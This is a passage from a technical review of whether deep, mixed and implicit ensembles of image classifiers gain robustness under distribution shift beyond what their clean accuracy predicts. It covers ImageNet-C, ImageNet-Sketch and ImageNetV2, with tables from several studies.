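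As an invented example, suppose the line for sketches has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −2.2. A network with a clean accuracy of 76% has log-odds of 1.15, so the line predicts log-odds of 1.15 − 2.2 = −1.05 on sketches, or an accuracy of 26.0%. For a clean accuracy of 78%, the prediction is 1.27 − 2.2 = −0.93, or 28.2%.

Suppose a single network scores 76% on photographs and 26.0% on sketches, and an ensemble of such networks scores 78% and 28.2%. The ensemble is 2.2 points better on sketches, but its effective robustness is zero, because any ordinary network that scores 78% on photographs should do equally well on sketches. If the ensemble had scored 31.0% on sketches, its effective robustness would be 2.8 points.

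The ensemble in this example removes 8% of the single network's errors on photographs but only 3% of its errors on sketches. ResNet-50 ensembles showed the same pattern on ImageNet-C, with a larger gain in points but a smaller share of errors removed. A line with a slope of 1 predicts this pattern for any network that becomes more accurate, so the pattern is not evidence that ensembles become less effective under corruption.

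A useful method has to raise both effective robustness and accuracy on the shifted images. Taori and colleagues found that networks trained to resist adversarial changes were on average 6.7 points above the line on one set of video frames. But the ResNet-50 networks with such training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ordinary ResNet-50s, and were above the line only because their clean accuracy had fallen even further. Ensembles clearly meet the second requirement, higher accuracy on the shifted images.

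### How closely single networks follow a line

Miller and colleagues tested the trend between clean accuracy and accuracy on shifted test sets with more than 3,000 models. For 219 ImageNet models, clean accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, a test set of newly collected photographs. Longer training, more training images of the same kind and different training settings changed both accuracies but kept models on the same trend lines. Even architectures as different as convolutional networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers shared a line. If an ensemble is also on the line, averaging networks improves accuracy on the shifted images only as much as the gain in clean accuracy predicts.

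The trend is less reliable for corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, clean accuracy explained 99.0% of the variation in accuracy under fog and 94.0% under changed brightness, but the trend was much weaker for Gaussian noise. When single networks with the same clean accuracy differ widely on the shifted images, the trend line predicts each one's accuracy poorly, so an ensemble's small distance above the line is weak evidence of an advantage.

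### Ensembles on the trend

Abe and colleagues took the 78 standard ImageNet models from the 2020 study, each with a different architecture. They added five separately trained copies each of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which makes 93 single networks. They then built three kinds of ensemble:

- **Deep ensembles** of four copies of the same architecture. There are five ways to leave out one copy of five, so each architecture gives five ensembles, or 15 in all.
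- **Mixed ensembles** of four different models. The researchers sorted the 78 models into groups of similar clean accuracy and drew four at random from a group, so that no member was much weaker than the others.
- **Implicit ensembles** based on ResNet-50. Two used dropout, and ten used MIMO, in which one network learns to make several predictions at once.

None of the three kinds was more accurate on shifted images than its clean accuracy predicted. The researchers also extended the comparison from accuracy to the NLL, the Brier score and a measure of calibration, plotting each score on shifted images against the same score on clean ones. Their main ImageNet plots use ImageNetV2. The table gives the share of variation ($R^2$) that a straight line explains there:

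| Score | 93 single networks | 274 ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| NLL | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Brier score | 0.985 | 0.991 |
| Calibration error (squared version) | 0.090 | 0.113 |

For the first three scores, both groups follow a line almost perfectly, but these could be two parallel lines. Abe and colleagues therefore also compare the fitted coefficients and report that they differ by at most 1%. For classification error, the coefficients are 0.105 for single networks and 0.101 for ensembles. These are probably intercepts rather than slopes, because a slope of 0.1 would mean that ten more points of clean error add only one point on ImageNetV2. Lines with equal intercepts can still have different slopes, so the plots, in which the two groups lie on top of each other, are better evidence that both follow the same line.

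Only 15 of the 274 ensembles are deep ensembles, and about 259 are mixed. The deep ensembles cover only three architectures, and any two of the same architecture share three of their four members. The study therefore tests mixed ensembles much more extensively than deep ensembles.

The result for implicit ensembles is weak evidence about averaging separate networks. The main text also lists BatchEnsemble among the methods that showed no effective robustness, although the appendix includes only dropout and MIMO models. On CIFAR-10, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* found that BatchEnsemble behaves more like one network than like a true ensemble. Such a method should follow the single-network trend whether or not true ensembles do.

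Calibration hardly follows a trend in the ImageNet data. A straight line explains only about a tenth of the variation, because the networks split into two groups, one well calibrated on ImageNetV2 and one poorly calibrated. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensembles are no better calibrated on ImageNetV2 than single networks with similar clean calibration, but effective robustness has no precise meaning for this score without a clear trend line. With the usual measure, ECE, they did find some effective robustness for ensembles on CIFAR-10.1.

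This does not necessarily contradict the large improvements in calibration on ImageNet-C. Those experiments compared an ensemble with a single network of the same architecture. The 78 models vary widely in calibration, so an ensemble can be much better calibrated than its members yet no better calibrated than some other single network.

### ImageNet-C at three severities

The results on ImageNet-C are in the appendix and cover four of the 15 corruption types (brightness, contrast, fog and Gaussian noise), none of which is a blur. They include only severities 1, 3 and 5, so they cover 12 of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity.

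At high severity, single networks can deviate from the trend line. Abe and colleagues report that ensembles and single networks overlap heavily in the plots even at severity 5, and conclude that ensembles have no effective robustness there either. But they give no fitted lines or numbers for these plots, and overlap is weaker evidence for that conclusion than a shared trend line. If single networks with the same clean accuracy are spread over ten points under heavy noise, an ensemble could beat their average by two points and still fall well within their range.

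The ResNet-50 results of Yeo and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how large any extra gain might be. The calculation needs a slope, and the two networks from the original ImageNet-C paper suggest one. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the log-odds of being right rose by 0.90 on clean photographs and by 0.87 on corrupted ones, a slope of 0.97. With a slope of 1 and a line through Yeo's single ResNet-50, the predictions are as follows. (The accuracies under corruption are conversions from mCE.)

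| System | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under corruption (%) | Predicted (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 0 |
| Deep ensemble of eight | 78.5 | 44.4 | 43.8 | 0.6 |
| Cross-domain ensemble of eight | 78.4 | 46.5 | 43.7 | 2.8 |

The deep ensemble's higher clean accuracy accounts for about 4 of the 4.6 points that it gained. A slope of 1.15 would account for the other 0.6 as well, and two networks are too few to estimate the slope that precisely. This agrees with Abe and colleagues. The gain of the cross-domain ensemble, whose members each see a differently filtered image, is harder to explain by clean accuracy, because the slope would have to be about 1.7.

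Abe and colleagues tested mixed ensembles whose members had different architectures but all had ordinary training on the original images. Their result therefore doesn't rule out effective robustness in ensembles whose members differ in training data or training method.

### Disagreement on shifted images

Many researchers had explained the robustness of ensembles by the diversity of their members. Training on the same photographs makes the members agree on similar images but doesn't require them to agree on unfamiliar ones, so their predictions should vary more on unfamiliar images and the ensemble should become less confident.

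The members' predictions vary more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But each member is also less certain on shifted images, and predictions vary more on any difficult image, shifted or not. Abe and colleagues separated the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty by comparing ordinary and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. If unfamiliarity causes extra disagreement, predictions should still vary more on the shifted images.

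For ensembles of five AlexNets, the curves of expected variance against the members' uncertainty were almost identical on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The same was true for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, a set with the same ten classes whose images come partly from ImageNet. In both cases, the area under the curve was only about 1% larger for the shifted images (ImageNetV2 and CINIC-10). To check whether such differences could be due to chance, the researchers mixed the ordinary and shifted images, reassigned them at random 100 times and recalculated the difference each time. Many of the differences were not significant.

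The exceptions came mainly from synthetic corruptions. For example, DenseNet-169 networks disagreed noticeably more than expected under the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C. These exceptions were not consistent across architectures, and Abe and colleagues gave more weight to the natural shifts, where results were steadier. This choice leaves out some of the cases most relevant to ImageNet-C.

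For contrast, they fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, to 25 points on one side of a line. On the other side, where it had no data, its variance was much higher even after they controlled for the noise in the data. So the test can detect extra variance when it exists.

The result also helps explain why averaging improves the Brier score more on corrupted images. The gain from averaging equals the variance of the members' predictions. If that variance depends only on how uncertain the members are, averaging helps as much on an ordinary photograph as on a foggy one when the members are equally uncertain about both. The average gain would then be larger on foggy images because the members are uncertain about more of them.

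### The same images improve with a larger network

Abe and colleagues found that an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one wider network outperformed a single ResNet-18 on mostly the same images. The two systems' per-image changes in Brier score had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1 (0.772 on the published plot's label). Their accuracies were almost equal, at 94.26% and 94.28% on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% and 86.26% on CIFAR-10.1.

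A second comparison, between four VGG-11 networks and the same wider network, gave correlations of 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on CINIC-10.

Some correlation is inevitable because both changes are measured from the same network's score. When that network is badly wrong on an image, almost any other system will improve on it. Even if the three systems' scores were independent and equally variable, the two changes would have a correlation of 0.5. The researchers therefore compared the results with controls in which both improved systems were ensembles or both were single networks, and found no statistically significant difference. The improvements from an ensemble and a larger network thus seem to differ about as much as those from two ensembles, although the test does not rule out a difference.

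Neither comparison included corruptions or sketches, so they don't show that a larger network can replace an ensemble on ImageNet-C.

### The wider network that fell short

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that networks with twice as many filters did not match an ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The findings of the two studies can both be right because they address different questions.

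The 2019 experiment changed network size by a fixed amount and measured the result, whereas Abe and colleagues compared systems that were equally accurate on clean images. If doubling the filters adds little accuracy on clean images, the trend predicts little improvement on corrupted ones as well. The wider network and the ensemble can then both follow the trend, with the ensemble more accurate on both clean and corrupted images.

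The size of the wider network differed too. If every layer of the wider network in the 2022 study is four times as wide as in a ResNet-18, the network has about sixteen times the weights of one ResNet-18 and four times the weights of the whole ensemble. So a larger network can match an ensemble, but it may need more compute than the ensemble does.

The 2019 test also used different shifts, namely corruptions, including noise, for which clean accuracy is a weaker predictor of accuracy under shift. Ensembles could therefore have an advantage under noise that does not appear on CIFAR-10.1 or CINIC-10.

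Abe and colleagues regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network on both ordinary and shifted images, and they note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. They object only to the belief that an ensemble solves robustness problems that an equally accurate single network would still have.

### What a fitted trend cannot show

The trend comes from existing models rather than a controlled experiment, and the 78 networks differ in depth, width, design and training all at once. A network on the line at 78% clean accuracy may owe that accuracy to a better architecture, which someone who has to use ResNet-50 cannot adopt. The trend shows that some single network does as well as the ensemble, but not that enlarging a given network will make it do as well.

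The trend line also depends on which networks are used to fit it. Taori and colleagues note that, for some shifts, accuracy on the shifted data may depend on architecture as well as clean accuracy. If ResNets are below the general trend on a certain corruption, an ensemble of ResNets could be well above the ResNet line and still be level with the overall one. Estimating a family's slope requires networks of several sizes from that family, because five copies of one architecture have almost the same clean accuracy.

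Scatter around the trend line can hide small effects. With an $R^2$ of 0.994, networks typically deviate from the line by about 8% of the spread between them. If the networks' error rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, that is roughly half a point, about as large as the unexplained gain in the estimate for ImageNet-C. Averaging over many independent ensembles would reveal an effect of this size, but averaging over 15 overlapping ones may not. The number of test images is a smaller problem, because with 50,000 sketches and an accuracy of 26%, chance moves the measured accuracy by less than half a point.

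Holding clean accuracy fixed also leaves out part of an ensemble's benefit. Averaging raises clean accuracy, which raises accuracy on shifted images. Someone who already has a trained ResNet-50 and wants fewer mistakes in fog benefits from the whole improvement, including the part that comes from higher clean accuracy. Effective robustness matters more to someone choosing between an ensemble and another way of reaching the same clean accuracy.

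### Pretraining and sketches

Unlike ordinary ensembles, some single networks are far above the trend line on ImageNet-Sketch. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, fitted a trend to 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and found that clean accuracy predicted accuracy on sketches well. They then added 55 networks that were pretrained on other, often much larger, datasets and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

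Many of these pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness on sketches. But on ImageNetV2, none was more than 1.80 points above the trend line, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion pairs of images and captions. In the 2020 study, training on more data was also the main exception to the trend, but it didn't reliably put networks above the line. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes was 2.1 points above it, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below.

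Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing two reasons a network may fail. The input may be of a kind missing from its training images, such as a drawing, or the network may have learned a misleading pattern from those images, such as cats appearing indoors. They argue that pretraining helps with the first problem but not the second.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a linear classifier learns from images that vary only in certain directions (they vary in shape, say, but all are taken in daylight). Gradient descent adjusts the weights in those directions and leaves all the others at their starting values. The final weights are

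$$\hat w=w^{*}_{\mathrm{ref}}+\mathrm{proj}_{W_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\perp}}\,w_{\mathrm{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the training images. The second is the part of the starting weights $w_{\mathrm{init}}$ that lies outside the directions in which those images vary. The second term matters for nighttime images but not for daytime ones, and pretraining can give it a useful value instead of a random one.

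The formula suggests that if the members' random starting weights are centred on zero and the ensemble averages their raw scores, the random parts cancel as members are added, and the ensemble approaches a single classifier that started from zero. In this model, averaging removes the errors that random starts cause on unfamiliar images, but it adds no information about what such images look like. Real networks are not linear, so this is only an analogy, but it fits the finding that ordinary ensembles stay on the line.

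To test the idea on real networks, the researchers altered ImageNet in four ways. In two of these shifts, the images contained nothing unseen in training. One shift changed the proportions of the classes, and the other broke a link between colour tint and certain classes that had held in training. Pretrained vision transformers had almost no effective robustness to these two shifts. The other two gave the images an unfamiliar tint or turned them upside down, and there pretraining helped substantially.

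They also trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from sketches and used it to split ImageNet-Sketch into images that could pass for ImageNet photographs and those that could not. Pretrained networks had much higher effective robustness on the second group. This supports the explanation, though some of the benefit may come from drawings in the pretraining data.

The CLIP ensemble of Kumar and colleagues shows how an ensemble can get effective robustness from one of its members. The fine-tuned model scored 81.7% on photographs and 40.5% on sketches. A line through that point with a slope of 1 on logit axes gives a rough estimate of the sketch accuracy to expect at other clean accuracies. For the zero-shot model, which scored 68.4% on photographs, the line predicts 24.8% on sketches. The model scored 48.2%, 23 points more. For the plain average of the two models, the line predicts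 41.2%, and the ensemble scored 52.0%, 11 points more.

The ensemble thus kept about half of the zero-shot model's effective robustness and was almost 14 points more accurate on photographs. It is well above the line, but so is the zero-shot model, which is one of its members. The mixed ensembles in the 2022 study had no member well above the line, because all 78 models had trained only on the standard ImageNet photographs.

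### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later theory has mostly supported the 2022 conclusion. Dern and colleagues (2025) proved that ensembles of simplified networks match one very wide model. They also ran experiments with real neural networks that predict house prices from 12,000 training examples. Ensembles of small members differed clearly from a single large network, and the difference shrank as the members grew, though less sharply than in the simplified models. The equivalence may therefore be less exact for ImageNet networks, which have to fit over a million images.

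Other results, however, suggest that ensembles can beat the trend. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zhang and Bottou in which an ensemble of small networks substantially outperformed one larger network out of distribution, although the two did about equally well on ordinary data. That would count as effective robustness as Taori and colleagues define it. The 2026 paper also reports that Yang and others reached the same conclusion in 2025 when they matched the number of training steps. But it also cites a 2026 study by Mandal and others, who gained more from training each member better than from adding members.

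This disagreement may depend on what "out of distribution" means in each experiment. A network that has to adapt to a new task can benefit from a wide range of features, including some it didn't need for its original classes, and separately trained ensemble members may supply that range. On ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Sketch, the classes stay the same and the network doesn't adapt, so extra features may help less.

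Research on language models suggests that a single network may not always be able to match an ensemble. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that, when training text was limited, adding members to an ensemble brought its loss toward a lower limit than enlarging a single model did. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) predicts that, beyond a certain scale, splitting a fixed budget among more members gives a lower loss than using it for one larger model, provided that the fitted scaling laws still hold there. If the same were true of image classifiers, there might be no single network as accurate as the best ensembles. But these results concern loss on text, and they don't show that an ensemble is more robust than its accuracy predicts.

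For ImageNet-C, *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) adds what the older studies lacked, the accuracy of a deep ensemble at every severity:

| Severity | Single network (%) | Deep ensemble (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 73.1 | 2.7 | 9% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 63.3 | 66.6 | 3.3 | 9% | 0.14 |
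| 3 | 56.6 | 60.4 | 3.9 | 9% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 45.1 | 49.5 | 4.4 | 8% | 0.18 |
| 5 | 32.0 | 36.0 | 4.0 | 6% | 0.18 |

The gain in points rises up to severity 4 and then falls slightly, while the share of errors removed is steady at first and drops at the end. If the trend line had a slope of 1 at every severity, an ensemble without effective robustness would have the same gain in log-odds throughout, but the measured gain in log-odds grows by about a third from severity 1 to severity 5. Averaging may give a little extra protection against strong corruption, or the line for single networks may be steeper at high severities, in which case any more accurate network would show the same growth. To tell which, researchers would have to fit a separate line at each severity to single transformers that cover a range of clean accuracies.

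## Experiments that change the architecture or the kind of ensemble

Deep ensembles of vision transformers gain about as much on ImageNet-C as ensembles of convolutional networks do. In a July 2026 comparison, an ensemble of four transformers was 2.3 to 4.0 percentage points more accurate than a single one, depending on the severity of the corruption. On clean photographs, adding a network trained on different data can improve accuracy several times as much as adding a second copy of the same network. Training large networks to disagree usually makes the ensemble worse. Implicit ensembles have mixed results.

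### Vision transformers on ImageNet-C

*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* tests ViT-B/16, a transformer that cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and uses attention layers to combine information across them. The network had already trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the standard ImageNet. They compared a single network with three ensembles of four members:

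- a deep ensemble of four networks, each fine-tuned separately
- σN-Ens, the implicit ensemble that the paper proposes
- LoRA-Ensemble, an older implicit ensemble that freezes the pretrained network and gives each member its own small additions to the attention layers

In σN-Ens, the members differ in their normalisation layers. Such a layer brings each feature to a standard scale and then multiplies it by a learned factor. Each member has its own factors and its own final layer, and the members share all other weights. For member $m$, the layer computes

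$$\sigma\mathrm{Norm}_m(x)=\sigma(\gamma_m)\odot\mathrm{norm}(x)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each learned number in $\gamma_m$ into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. A member with a factor near 0 ignores that feature. (On a pretrained network, an extra constant in each layer restores the original scale, so the features are unchanged when fine-tuning starts.)

The members train on the same images with the same loss, so ordinary training gives them no reason to use different features. The researchers therefore add a term to the loss. With $s_{m,i}$ for member $m$'s factor on feature $i$, the term is

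$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{e^{s_{m,i}/\tau}}{\sum_{m'=1}^{M}e^{s_{m',i}/\tau}}$$

Suppose there are two members. If both have a factor of 0.5 for some feature, the inner sum is −1.39. If their factors are 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is −1.97 at a temperature $\tau$ of 0.5 and −8.00 at a temperature of 0.1. Training lowers the loss, so this term pushes the members to divide the features among themselves, more strongly at lower temperatures.

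These are the results on ImageNet-C, averaged over the 15 corruption types and three runs:

| System | Score | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Accuracy (%) | 82.1 | 73.8 | 68.0 | 62.7 | 53.0 | 39.9 |
| Deep ensemble | Accuracy (%) | 83.7 | 76.1 | 70.9 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 43.9 |
| σN-Ens | Accuracy (%) | 82.3 | 74.9 | 69.2 | 64.0 | 54.5 | 41.5 |
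| LoRA-Ensemble | Accuracy (%) | 83.3 | 76.3 | 71.4 | 66.9 | 58.8 | 46.0 |
| Single network | NLL | 0.67 | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.67 | 2.26 | 3.19 |
| Deep ensemble | NLL | 0.59 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.46 | 1.98 | 2.83 |
| σN-Ens | NLL | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.58 | 2.14 | 3.02 |
| LoRA-Ensemble | NLL | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.22 | 1.46 | 1.91 | 2.72 |

The deep ensemble removed about 9% of the single network's errors on clean photographs and 8% on corrupted ones. The ResNet-50 ensemble of Yeo and colleagues, which had twice as many members, removed 12% and 8%. The deep ensemble's accuracy gains are also close to the 2.7 to 4.4 points in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, so two separate comparisons indicate that averaging still helps transformers under corruption.

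The deep ensemble and σN-Ens were both much better calibrated than the single network. The single network's ECE was 4.2% at severity 1, 6.0% at severity 3, 7.5% at severity 4 and 9.6% at severity 5. At severities 1 to 5, the deep ensemble's ECE was 1.5, 1.5, 1.8, 1.6 and 0.9%, and σN-Ens's was 1.7, 1.5, 1.4, 1.0 and 1.7%. σN-Ens matched the deep ensemble's calibration but had only about 40% of its accuracy gain.

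LoRA-Ensemble was 0.4 points less accurate than the deep ensemble on clean photographs but 2.1 points more accurate at severity 5. Its lead under corruption therefore can't come from higher clean accuracy. Freezing the pretrained network may preserve features that full fine-tuning on ImageNet weakens. But the comparison doesn't include a single network with the same small additions, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from averaging.

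LoRA-Ensemble's calibration varied widely between runs. On clean photographs, its ECE averaged 6.1% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points. Those figures would fit two runs near 1% and one near 17%.

The two implicit ensembles save memory but not computation. The single network has 86.6 million parameters, σN-Ens 88.9 million, LoRA-Ensemble 91.2 million and the deep ensemble 346.3 million. All three ensembles need about four times the single network's computation for each image, because every member processes the image separately.

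### Calibration on CIFAR-100-C

The deep ensemble had low calibration error on ImageNet-C but not on CIFAR-100-C, where the same paper also tested convolutional networks trained from scratch. The CIFAR results are only indirect evidence about ImageNet-C, because CIFAR-100-C has much smaller images and 100 classes instead of 1,000.

| Network | System | Accuracy, severity 1 (%) | Accuracy, severity 5 (%) | ECE, severity 1 (%) | ECE, severity 5 (%) |
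|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, from scratch | Deep ensemble | 75.8 | 49.0 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| | σN-Ens | 78.0 | 52.6 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-50, from scratch | Deep ensemble | 68.5 | 35.7 | 6.4 | 22.1 |
| | σN-Ens | 67.5 | 34.5 | 4.8 | 20.2 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | Single network | 86.6 | 61.3 | 8.2 | 23.6 |
| | Deep ensemble | 87.4 | 62.8 | 5.4 | 17.1 |
| | σN-Ens | 86.9 | 61.1 | 3.1 | 12.7 |

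The dataset seems to matter more here than the architecture for whether deep ensembles stay calibrated under corruption. In the last three rows, the deep ensemble of transformers also reached an ECE of 17% on CIFAR-100-C, so poor calibration is not limited to convolutional networks such as the WideResNet. In the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, an ensemble of convolutional networks had a median ECE of only 3.2% on ImageNet-C.

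The likely reason is that an ensemble's calibration under corruption depends heavily on how overconfident its members are to begin with. At severity 5, averaging lowered the transformer's ECE by similar amounts on the two datasets, 8.7 points on ImageNet-C and 6.6 points on CIFAR-100-C. But the single transformer's ECE was 9.6% on ImageNet-C and 23.6% on CIFAR-100-C, so averaging removed nearly all of the calibration error on ImageNet-C and only about a quarter of it on CIFAR-100-C.

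σN-Ens did far better than the deep ensemble on the WideResNet but only slightly better on ResNet-50, so its advantage is not general either. (The paper also lists an ECE of 22.9% for a deep ensemble of WideResNets on clean CIFAR-100. It copies that figure from earlier work, and the figure is hard to reconcile with 5.6% on mildly corrupted images.)

### Members that start from one pretrained network

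All the transformer ensembles in this comparison are limited as tests of averaging because every member comes from the same pretrained network. Members of an ordinary deep ensemble start from different random weights, but these members differ at the start only in the new final layer and the order of the images. They also have little time to diverge, since fine-tuning takes 20,000 steps of 256 images, or about four passes through ImageNet, compared with 90 for the ResNet-50 networks of Ovadia and colleagues.

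In the linear model of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, part of the starting weights survives training and affects predictions only on unfamiliar images. Averaging the ensemble's members cancels this part if they start from different random weights, but not if they all start from the same pretrained ones. Members of a real ensemble will still differ somewhat after fine-tuning, but shared starting weights should reduce their disagreement most on unfamiliar images.

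Results on clean CIFAR-100 photographs suggest the same thing. The deep ensemble of pretrained transformers made about 5% fewer errors than a single transformer, while ensembles of three convolutional architectures trained from scratch made 11 to 12% fewer than their single networks. This evidence is indirect, and the two groups differ in architecture as well as starting weights. On ImageNet, the pretrained transformers showed no such shortfall. A direct test would compare an ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained network with an ensemble fine-tuned from several.

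σN-Ens restricts its members further, since they can only reweight features that the shared network already computes. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* formalises this by splitting the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among members into two parts:

$$I[Y;(\theta,\phi)\mid x]=I[Y;\theta\mid x]+I[Y;\phi\mid x,\theta]$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $Y$ is the predicted class, $\theta$ stands for the weights that compute the features and $\phi$ for the members' factors. The first part is the disagreement between networks that extract different features. The second is the disagreement that remains when the features are the same and only their weighting varies. A deep ensemble can have both kinds of disagreement, but σN-Ens can have only the second.

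The researchers expected the second part to be enough for corrupted photographs, in which the network still finds familiar features, but not for images of unknown classes. This matches their ImageNet results, in which σN-Ens stayed calibrated under corruption but was slightly worse than a single network at detecting unknown classes that resemble the known ones. A sketch belongs to a known class but lacks many familiar features, so it is hard to guess from these results how σN-Ens would do on ImageNet-Sketch.

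### Mixing architectures, training methods and data

A mixed ensemble avoids the problem of near-identical members. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, paired one ResNet-50 with networks whose training differed from its own to varying degrees. For the main comparison, they used only partners with a clean accuracy of 74 to 78%, so that no pair would win just because one member was much stronger. They calibrated each network with temperature scaling before combining the pair.

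The ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 76.5%. These are some of its partners:

| Partner | What differs | Partner's accuracy (%) | Images only one member gets right (%) | Pair's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | Random start | 76.2 | 8.5 | 77.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture (convolutional) | 76.9 | 11.4 | 78.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture (transformer) | 74.6 | 14.7 | 78.9 |
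| SimCLR | Training method | 75.6 | 12.8 | 78.4 |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | Method and data | 76.6 | 21.4 | 83.2 |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Method and data | 75.5 | 23.0 | 83.4 |

SimCLR first learns to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture, then learns the classes. ALIGN, like CLIP, learns from images paired with text.

Replacing the second ResNet-50 with a transformer improved the pair by 1.5 points, even though the transformer was less accurate on its own. Changing both the method and the training data gave a gain of about 6 points. ALIGN and CLIP learned from far larger datasets than ImageNet, so part of this gain probably comes from information that ImageNet does not contain.

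The partners that differed more from the ResNet-50 helped because they were right on more of the images it got wrong, and because the pair chose the right answer more often when only one of its networks was right. The accuracies in the table imply that the pair of ResNet-50 networks did so on about 60% of such images, and the pair with ALIGN on about 80%.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that a smaller version of CLIP did better on human-made objects and the ResNet-50 did better on animals and other natural things. Combining them helped because when only one network classified an image correctly, it tended to be the more confident of the two, so the ensemble usually gave its answer. Two ResNet-50 networks did not specialise in different kinds of object.

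Adding a weaker network to a stronger one can improve accuracy if the gap between them is not too large. Pairing the ResNet-50 with BiT-1k, a network pretrained on a much larger collection, gave an accuracy of 84.3%, compared with 82.9% for BiT-1k alone. But adding the ResNet-50 to ViT-G/14, a very large transformer, lowered its accuracy from 88.9% to 88.4%. Among the strongest networks in the study, adding the ResNet-50 raised the accuracy of those that were up to 9 points better than it and lowered the accuracy of those that were 12 or more points better.

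All these accuracies are for clean photographs. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did not test the pairs on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-Sketch, and gains on clean photographs may not predict gains on those datasets. For example, Kumar and colleagues' CLIP pair gained far more on sketches than on clean photographs. On ImageNet-C, Mohammad's mix of convolutional networks and transformers beat a deep ensemble, but that result is provisional.

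Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison on ImageNet-C in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They built 427 mixed ensembles from 92 ImageNet architectures, each with four networks of similar performance, and compared them with three deep ensembles. When the members' average NLL was the same, the mixed ensembles generally had a somewhat better NLL than the deep ensembles. The paper reports this result only as a plot, and three deep ensembles are weak evidence for it.

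The strength of the individual networks mattered much more than their variety. The best ensembles on both clean and corrupted images consisted of the best individual networks, even though these networks made very similar predictions. Someone choosing from a fixed pool of ImageNet networks should therefore look for accuracy first and variety second.

This fits the 2022 finding by Abe's group that mixed ensembles of ordinary ImageNet networks have no effective robustness. It seems to conflict with the pairs tested by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, in which variety added 6 points, but the largest gains there came from partners trained on different data. A partner that differed only in architecture added about 1 to 2 points more than a second ResNet-50 did.

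### Training members to disagree

Instead of collecting networks that happen to differ, researchers can train the members together and reward them for disagreeing. Abe and colleagues tested four ways of doing this. The simplest to explain uses the gap between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss, which is zero when all members make the same prediction. With $L_{\mathrm{ens}}$ for the ensemble's loss and $J$ for the gap, the members minimise

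$$L_{\mathrm{ens}}+(1+\gamma)J$$

At $\gamma=0$ this is the members' average loss, so each network trains as it would in an ordinary deep ensemble. A negative $\gamma$ lowers the penalty for disagreement. At $\gamma=-0.9$, a member's poor prediction adds little to the loss as long as the members' averaged prediction is good. A positive $\gamma$ makes the members more alike.

On clean ImageNet photographs, ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks had these accuracies:

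| Setting | $\gamma$ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong encouragement to disagree | −0.9 | 70.2 |
| Moderate encouragement | −0.5 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary training | 0 | 71.5 |
| Slight discouragement | 0.1 | 71.4 |

Most of the other experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so they are indirect evidence. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. Of the 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on 29%.

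Large networks lose more because most of their predictions are already correct and confident. Suppose three members each give the correct class a probability of 0.98. Their disagreement can increase only if at least one of them becomes less sure. If one drops to 0.50, the average falls to 0.82 and the NLL rises from 0.02 to 0.20. Disagreement is useful on images that the members would otherwise get wrong, but there is no way to identify those images in advance during training. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the CIFAR-10 test images that the training had affected most.

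Small networks make fewer confident, correct predictions, so training them to disagree can do less harm. The same could be true of large networks on strongly corrupted images, since the single ViT-B/16 was wrong on 60% of the images at severity 5. But the ensemble members learn from clean photographs, and if training for disagreement makes them worse at recognising objects in those, they may be worse on corrupted images too. On CIFAR-10.1, encouraging disagreement had the same effects as on CIFAR-10, but that shift is mild, so the result is only weak evidence about heavy noise or fog.

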